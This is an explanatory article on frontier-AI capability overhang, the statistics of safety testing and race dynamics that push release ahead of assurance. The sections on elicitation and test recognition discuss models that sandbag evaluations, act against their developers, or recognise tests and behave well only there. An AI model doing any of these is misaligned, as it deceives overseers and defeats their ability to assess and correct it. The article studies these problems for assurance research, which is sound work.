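# Capability overhang and pressure to deploy: whether safety assurance can keep pace with AI capabilities

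## What capability overhang, assurance and deployment pressure mean

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the limit of what current methods can produce. The few companies that build such models must decide whether each one is safe enough to release, often without knowing everything it can do. Researchers call this condition a capability overhang. The companies also face deployment pressure, meaning the money, market position or national advantage that they or their governments stand to lose by waiting. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence open to challenge, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether assurance can keep pace with the models' abilities.

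On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI defines a model as critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

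OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules, but continued testing. On 1 September its rival Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the model as the most advanced in the world for coding and knowledge work. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), in *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), reported market rumours that Google was building a stronger coding model to catch up. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that Astra's training had been complete for some time.

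OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) on the day of Anthropic's launch. Further tests had resolved the doubt about Astra's abilities by showing that the model met the critical threshold. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards brought the risk low enough, and it released Astra two days later.

### Three meanings of "overhang"

The oldest use of "overhang" concerns hardware. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagined computing power doubling for years before anyone found the algorithms for human-like intelligence. A huge stock of cheap computers would then be ready to run them, and copies of the new AI could soon outnumber people. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a time.

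Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the idea in a model of how fast a human-level system might improve. In this model, the rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power", the effort people or machines apply, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter on this model, doubted that much spare hardware would be left to buy, because if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will probably have used plenty of it on the way to human level.

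Later forum posts broadened the term. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), published on the forum LessWrong, focused on unspent money rather than unused hardware. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital. They could therefore afford a project 100 times larger almost immediately, if their executives wanted one. By 2023 the term had so many meanings that another post, *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), advised people to avoid the phrase or define it every time. The best definition it offered was how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Hardware overhang still matters in arguments about delaying AI development, because computing power may accumulate during a pause.

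Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, used "overhang" in a different sense. When GPT-4 came out, Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 321* that the model, like GPT-3 before it, had a capability overhang, meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. People would find out together over the following years. Clark added that this also left the full range of possible misuses unknown at release.

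In January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* used "capability overhang" in a third sense, to mean the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI illustrated this gap with the heavier computing use of its "power users". "Adoption gap" is a clearer name for it.

An adoption gap is a reason to move faster, and OpenAI's remedies for it include wider access and customizable tools, but undiscovered abilities call for caution because any of them could be harmful. People who explore new uses for a released model are also searching for its hidden abilities, and any dangerous ones they find are already available to the public.

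From here on, "capability overhang" means, much as it does for Clark, abilities that a model has, alone or with added tools and computing power, but that its assessors have not yet found. The definition includes tools and computing power because a finished model can gain abilities with no change to the base model, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. A user can let the model compute for longer on each problem, build software around it, or combine it with something the developer never had, such as classified data. *Position* argues that forecasting the size of the overhang becomes more important as evaluators get worse at drawing out a model's full abilities.

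### How a model gets from training to release

Developers first train a base model on vast amounts of data, using computing power that few companies can afford. They then refine it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Goemans and colleagues note that post-training has taken a growing share of the effort since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived.

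Testing starts well before this work ends. OpenAI warned about Astra while it was still developing the model, and its staff were already using it. Using a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release, is called internal deployment, and it carries its own risks. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the incident and Astra's test results as evidence of growing risk. By Astra's launch, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company required its models to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether they behave as intended, before staff could use them.

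Developers can limit who gets a model and which of its abilities they can use. Anthropic offered one model as Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also added automatic monitoring to all public use of Astra that involves tools, to catch the model acting beyond its instructions. Developers who release in steps so that they and society can learn from use call this iterative deployment.

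Developers make most of these decisions. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written rules aimed at frontier developers, and the EU's code of practice calls for monitoring after release. But in Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The government learned of the planned delay because OpenAI chose to disclose it. A White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

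### What developers use as evidence

Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When a Google team put better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

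A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. For example, OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how often the model could use them to execute code of its choosing. OpenAI built this test because Astra had scored 100% on a public one and might have seen some of the answers in training. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

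When a model completes an attack in such a test, the result sets a lower bound on its ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have elicited it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current evaluations cannot provide strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

Developers can use test results as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot help anyone attack a power grid because skilled testers, with better tools than any likely attacker, tried and failed to make it do so. A critic could dispute the testers' skill, the assumptions about attackers, or the inference that attackers would fail because the testers did. Goemans and others published a template for such arguments in 2024.

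A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states what safeguards each capability level requires. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to Astra. The framework lists high-risk areas and requires safety evaluations before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated earlier models "High" for hacking. The next level, "Critical", requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

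### When a release is assured

Two quantities help compare the positions in this debate. Let U be the highest chance of serious harm over a given period, such as one year of use, that the evidence does not rule out. Let T be the highest chance that a decision-maker will tolerate, also called the acceptable-risk threshold. A release is assured when U is no greater than T. If U is greater, the difference between them is the assurance gap.

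U depends on the model and on what people know about it. A harmless model that nobody has tested has a high U, because no evidence rules out harm. T depends on who is deciding, and a company, a regulator and the public may each have a different T.

A simple formula shows how the condition can fail and how people can restore it. Suppose that harm requires a particular dangerous ability. Let *c* be the highest chance, given the evidence, that the model has this ability. Let *s* be the highest chance that a model with this ability causes serious harm despite the safeguards within the year. Then U = *c* × *s*. The numbers below are invented.

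| Situation | *c* | *s* | U | T | Assured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2% | 4% | 0.08% | 0.1% | Yes |
| New model, tests inconclusive | 50% | 4% | 2% | 0.1% | No |
| New model, better tests point to no ability | 2% | 4% | 0.08% | 0.1% | Yes |
| New model, better tests find the ability | 100% | 4% | 4% | 0.1% | No |
| Ability found, safeguards strengthened | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Yes |
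| Tests inconclusive, tolerance raised | 50% | 4% | 2% | 2% | Yes |

The older model passes. Its successor is more capable, the evaluators can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and U rises to twenty times the limit. Better evidence may lower U, but it can also raise it, as happened with Astra. Once tests have confirmed the ability, only *s* can still be improved, and in this example the safeguards must become forty times more reliable. The last row has the same model, tests and safeguards as the second, but the decision-maker has agreed to bear more risk.

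Real decisions are much less tidy. In its Astra announcements, OpenAI gave no figure for U or T, but wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor. That is evidence about *s*, but far from enough to determine its value, because an attacker can try many times and other layers of defence may stop an attempt that the model lets through. Both *c* and *s* also depend on how capable the model is, since a stronger one is worth more effort to a determined attacker.

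Even so, the frame helps to show where the disagreements lie. Goemans and colleagues name three ways model-centred governance can deteriorate: developers find it harder to elicit abilities, they find it harder to mitigate the ones they elicit, or the expected harm from a missed ability grows. The first two raise U directly. The third gives decision-makers reason to set a lower T, which leaves less room for error.

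People who expect testing to fall behind believe that each generation of models will raise U faster than evaluators and engineers can reduce it. Optimists about assurance expect better elicitation, stronger safeguards and monitoring after release to keep U under a fixed T. Others expect T to rise as people come to depend on AI and accept risks they would once have refused. This can be rational, since a larger benefit can justify a larger risk, but it can also happen without anyone weighing the two.

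Deployment pressure puts a developer at a disadvantage if it waits while U is still above T. This gives the developer reasons to accept weaker evidence, adopt a higher T or release without assurance. A developer may also count only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to that already created by competitors' models, which makes the same release easier to defend. Delay alone changes neither U nor T, but it gives evaluators and engineers time to lower U. Its value depends on how they use that time and on what rivals do meanwhile.

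## The argument that testing will fall behind capabilities

Pessimists about testing expect that the highest level of risk consistent with the evidence will rise, however skilled and honest the evaluators are. Tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, and users keep adding abilities after testing ends. When a failure would be rare and disastrous, evaluators may also need millions of trials without one before they can say much about how likely it is.

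### What a failed attempt shows

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, so a failed attempt at a task is weak evidence that the model can't do it. The model might succeed with more training, a different prompt or, as with GPT-4 Turbo, better software.

A model can also learn from material in its prompt. If it has part of a dangerous skill, it might learn the rest from a manual that an attacker pastes in, and evaluators who tested it without the manual would miss this. Even without such material, it is hard to predict real-world performance from a test score. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably answer about 60% of new questions of the same kind, but attackers' targets are not drawn from that set, so its success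 rate against them may be different.

Barnett and Thiergart see one use for negative results, in assessing misuse by people. Evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, which may be much less than everything it can do. If evaluators are better at this than any attacker and still can't get the model to do something dangerous, attackers will probably fail too. Developers can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training, or by letting them fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task. Evaluators lose this advantage if attackers obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because attackers can then do the same. State intelligence services are even harder to account for because their skills are secret and evaluators cannot know how skilled they themselves need to be.

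This argument does not cover a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. It might also deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging). Fine-tuning on worked examples may force a model to show a skill, but no such examples exist for an attack that humans have not yet invented.

Developers have tried to get around these limits by looking for weaker "precursor" abilities. Their frameworks assume that these will appear before the dangerous ones, leaving a safety buffer, or time to strengthen safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can count on this. The buffer may be shorter than the interval between tests, or a single advance may produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A better elicitation method could also bring out both at once in a model that had already passed its tests.

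### Abilities that arrive after the test

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such improvements. They reviewed techniques used after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. The original studies used different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need an estimated amount C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

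Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20. Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20.

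The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The review estimated that the computing for GPT-4 cost around $50 million, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. Far more people can therefore afford to improve a frontier model than to train one. Some techniques needed no fine-tuning but made each answer much more expensive, in a few cases by 100 times or more.

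These estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and were not highly confident in any single figure. Even if a calculator raises a model's score on a mathematics benchmark as much as 20 times the training would, the model does not improve that much overall, since a calculator helps only with calculation. They still thought the gains were large enough to justify a safety buffer. If evaluators expected users to achieve a fivefold gain, for instance, a developer could introduce safeguards once a model looked as capable as one with a fifth of the training needed to make it dangerous.

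Goemans and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with a broader account of "non-model gains", their term for improvements that do not come from a better base model. They sort these gains by what the user adds.

Inference gain comes from using more computation on each problem. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times more text as it worked. Another technique of this kind allowed a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published the weights of these models, and a developer has little control over how people use a model once its weights are public.

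Systems gain is the improvement in capability that comes from the tools and software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. People outside the company that developed the model can also build such systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for espionage. Building such a system takes skill, but once the method is public, anyone can copy it.

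Asset gain comes from combining a model with something that its developer and evaluators never had, such as a government's classified weapons research or private list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly estimate the effect. They cite the earlier review as evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training, but the review's largest gains were in mathematics and following instructions, so it is weak evidence about weapons. Relatively few organisations hold such assets, though some of them are among the most capable attackers.

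All of this makes what Goemans and colleagues call elicitation failure more likely, because a developer cannot try every tool, budget and data set that its users might use. The same gains can contribute to mitigation failure, in which developers know about a dangerous ability but cannot contain it. Strong safeguards on one company's model do little good if an attacker can match its abilities by running a freely available model for longer. Overhang cost, the expected harm from an ability that evaluators missed, depends on what the model can already do. An overlooked hacking trick would have mattered little in GPT-3 but could matter a great deal in a model that can already break into well-defended systems.

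Later systems may be even harder to test in advance. If models begin to learn continually from use, their weights will change after release, so the model in use will no longer be the one that passed testing. Goemans and colleagues note that attempts at continual learning often make a model forget older skills, which is why most models remain fixed. Some effects may also appear only at scale, for instance when many agents in a financial market react to one another.

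One objection is that the base model still limits what any of these additions can achieve. The best-known gains from such systems, including Big Sleep, came from models at or near the frontier. The objection implies that a developer that tests and protects the base model is still guarding what matters most. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, and want other controls to complement work on the model. But they argue that more people will be able to do dangerous things as widely available abilities improve, even if the most advanced abilities stay at the frontier. They also expect better base models to get more out of complex software, which would raise the limit.

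The objection narrows the pessimists' claim. Nobody has shown that tools can make a weak model arbitrarily strong, so evaluators can dismiss some dangers when a model falls far short of a danger threshold. The difficulty is with models near the threshold, because a fivefold gain could push them past it.

### Whether the hidden part has shrunk

When Clark wrote about GPT-4's capability overhang in 2023, developers had not yet begun to train models heavily with reinforcement learning. Some people in the field think the overhang has held steady or shrunk since then, because this training does much of the elicitation itself. The training also gives evaluators a point of comparison. Developers train models more on programming, where a computer can check the result, than on messy work such as running a shop. If a model does worse at the messy work, evaluators can assume as a precaution that better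 elicitation would make it as good at that work as it is at programming.

Those who hold this view also see limited room to improve a model's performance at inference time. Reasoning models already use a lot of computation on each answer, and one guess is that using far more would only give a model the abilities of one six to twelve months newer. They add that many of a model's mistakes seem to come from a lack of intelligence, which the software around it can't fix. When an expert writes a long prompt for a particular task, some of the intelligence in the result comes from the expert.

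People who think the overhang is still large reply that companies put much more effort into building the next model than into exploring the current one, so each release adds to what is unexplored. It is weak evidence against a large overhang that nobody can name a hidden ability today, since few people in 2020 could have listed what users would later get GPT-3 to do. The reasoning models also showed how much ability earlier training had left unused. The programming yardstick works only for tasks that somebody has thought of testing.

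Researchers could settle part of this by applying today's best methods to a model from 18 months ago and seeing how close it comes to current models. The GPT-4 Turbo result came from an experiment of this sort, but it concerned one class of software flaw in a model that predates the reasoning models. In the more recent case of Astra, OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in August and confirmed it within weeks. However, the model was still in development at the time of the first warning, so the ability may have grown in the meantime.

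The sceptics are probably right that the overhang is small in programming, since developers have strong commercial reasons to elicit that ability. This offers safety assurance limited help, because developers do not reward their models for designing pathogens, and a determined group might still elicit considerable ability there that commercial training had not brought out. One such ability can keep U high even if the average overhang is small.

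### The price of excluding rare failures

So far the doubt has been about whether a model can do something. For many releases evaluators also need to know how often it will fail, for example by giving a dangerous answer that its safeguards should have stopped. Suppose that this happens with probability *p* each time someone uses the model, and that evaluators run *n* independent trials without seeing it. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

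(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. After 300 patients without a death, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 1%.

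To show that a failure rate is at most one in a million, evaluators need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total. The expected number of failures in service is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, a formula that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million means a thousand expected failures a day.

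| Clean, independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | about 333,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The real number of failures may be far lower, or zero, but a run of that length without failures cannot rule out the figure in the last column. The table's first row matches the size of the 2026 experiment, which collected 9,000 replies from each model using only 90 prompts. Those replies would reveal less about how a model responds to a new prompt than replies to 9,000 different prompts would. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Google's Gemma did not refuse in 14.14% of its replies, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10%, but neither kind of reply counts as a failure under a strict definition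 that covers only harmful answers.

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Regulators commonly ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. Testers must therefore watch a program run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance that it will run for a billion more. That is about 115,000 years, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running at once.

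Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test record of a military-style command and control program. At the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. At the 130th, it was 70 times. Testers find and remove the common faults early, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

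A good track record provides limited assurance. If all *n* systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a model built to do things its predecessors could not.

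In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that driverless cars were no worse on those measures. Kalra and Paddock also noted that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

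Regulators do certify aircraft, and the safety record supports their decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers study the design as well as test the finished product. If that study makes them 95% confident that the system has no faults, then *n* hours without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. A new aircraft can also enter service in small numbers, so 10,000 hours of testing might be enough for the 100,000 hours flown in the first year. That year's experience then supports the next.

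Bloomfield and Rushby do not think this approach is available for machine learning, because nobody understands the internal workings of such a system well enough to justify the initial confidence. AI developers can start small, and a limited release does roughly this. But a developer can also release a new model to all its users at once, and the next version may come out before the first has much of a track record.

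The amount of testing required is easier to reach for chatbots than for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit to what testing can establish, and that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Confidence in such tests then depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether failures are correctly identified. A large developer can easily generate three million short replies, but it then has to grade them, and a grader that cannot recognise a certain kind of harm will report no failures of that kind, however often they occur.

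Long tasks are still slow to run in large numbers. Three million hacking operations of eight hours each would take 24 million hours. The most realistic tests therefore have few trials and give only loose bounds. If a model tried once to exploit each of 20 flaws and failed every time, the 95% upper bound on its success rate with similar flaws would still be about 14%.

Evaluators may be able to predict rare behaviours by extrapolating from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given bad behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities was found to rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a modest sample could be used to forecast what would appear across up to a thousand times as many queries. A test of a million queries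 could then provide a forecast for a billion, which is a serious answer to the objection that testing is too expensive. The method applies only to behaviours that evaluators have thought to look for, and it assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the sample.

### When a model can recognise the test

The rule of three requires independent trials that represent real use. Ordinary software usually meets this requirement if testers choose the inputs well, because a program should respond to the same input in the same way in a laboratory as in real use. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a password that is too easy to find, and behave differently. The trials are then not independent, because whatever leads the model to behave well in one is likely to do so in the next. A million clean results may therefore provide little more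 information than a handful.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of three million clean trials, only 30,000 then provide evidence about how it behaves in service. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that is an increase from 1,000 possible failures a day to 100,000. Evaluators who do not know that the model recognises 99% of the tests will keep reporting the bound of one in a million.

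If a model recognises every test and behaves safely in it, more trials cannot show whether the model is safe in service. An evaluator might start out 90% confident that a model is safe. She gives a 9% chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses, both in tests and in service, and a 1% chance that it fails at that rate in service but recognises and passes every test. After 10,000 clean trials, the 9% has fallen almost to zero, because a model that failed that often in tests would very probably have failed by then. The 1% has risen slightly, to 1.1%, because a model that recognises every test would produce a clean record. Another ten million clean trials would leave it at 1.1%. To lower it, she would need tests that the model cannot tell from real use, or evidence other than its behaviour in tests.

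## The forces that push release ahead of assurance

Waiting for better evidence that a model is safe benefits everyone the model might harm, but the developer absorbs the losses from the delay. If it releases early, it keeps most of the gain while other people bear most of the risk. Competition adds to the pressure, because even a developer that worries about the danger may expect a less careful rival to release first.

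### A race in which caution costs the lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this second problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and much later work builds on their model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). This is nearly the opposite of *s* in the earlier formula U = *c* × *s*, where it stood for a chance of harm. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

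Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − D. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − D to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

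*s* − D ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* ≤ D/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses D/*e*, or 1 if D/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* = 1, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* = 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level, for a payoff of 0.3, the same as it gets by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety to 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by losing. Neither team wants a disaster, but the leader accepts a 40% chance of one because it knows that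 being more careful would lead the follower to overtake it.

A longer lead or less enmity would break this chain. So would a technology in which skill counts for more than skipping precautions. The model represents this with a number μ: each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, while safety can cost a team at most 1. For μ = 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

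| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

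Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the danger also rises when teams know their positions in the race. For a team that doesn't know its position, skipping a precaution has only a small chance of deciding the race, but adds risk whenever that team wins. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. If this held for real developers, publishing test results might make them race harder.

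### Rivals that can respond to each other

That conclusion depends on teams choosing their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is small compared with the profits, the firms race. If it is large, each holds back as long as the other does. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

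Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A firm that can work unseen until release, as internal deployment allows, can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking an understanding. A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), adds distrust. If each firm thinks the other is likely enough never to stop, neither stops, and disaster is certain. Quicker detection does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

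Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons that labs rush. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to win the commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, it accounts for 44%.

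Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, and worked out how strongly the contest must reward speed for them to do so. The calculation therefore cannot show that labs will race this hard, but it suggests that if they do, making each lab pay for the harm it causes would leave much of the pressure in place.

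### When better safety buys more speed

A developer torn between caution and speed may use advances in safety research to move faster instead of reducing risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with a model by Robert Trager and others of the trade-off between safety and performance. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to make any given AI system safer. A developer can build the system it had planned at lower risk, or build a more powerful one at the old level of risk. Competition favours the second choice, which can cancel the whole safety benefit. This is called risk compensation, as when cyclists take more chances because they are wearing helmets.

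The effect has a limit, because a careless developer may already be building the most powerful system it can. It then cannot turn extra safety into performance, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Small improvements reduce risk less reliably when developers are moderately careful, because they could still build more powerful systems. In some versions of the model, better safety methods increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

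Better safeguards lower the planned model's U, and the developer then chooses a more capable model that brings U back up to T. A firm limit on T would still cap the risk, but the developer would have used up the margin for error.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing affects AI safety. Each developer in the model divides its computing between performance and safety. When computing gets cheaper, developers buy more for both purposes, so the effect on safety depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Multiplying both budgets by *k* multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by *k* to the power α − θβ, where α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with computing.

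Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both budgets. Its odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 40% if θ is 0.5 but halve if θ is 2, even though it spends four times as much on safety. The odds worsen whenever θ exceeds α/β, which is 1 here. The argument that safety will fall behind as computing grows amounts to claiming that θ exceeds α/β. Jensen and colleagues noted that far less research existed on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does.

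### Computing bills and stock listings

Frontier developers have to secure computing capacity well before they know what it will earn. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report described in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same period, its annual recurring revenue, a yearly figure projected from current sales, rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, according to *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026). Revenue has so far risen with computing capacity, which encourages the company to buy more.

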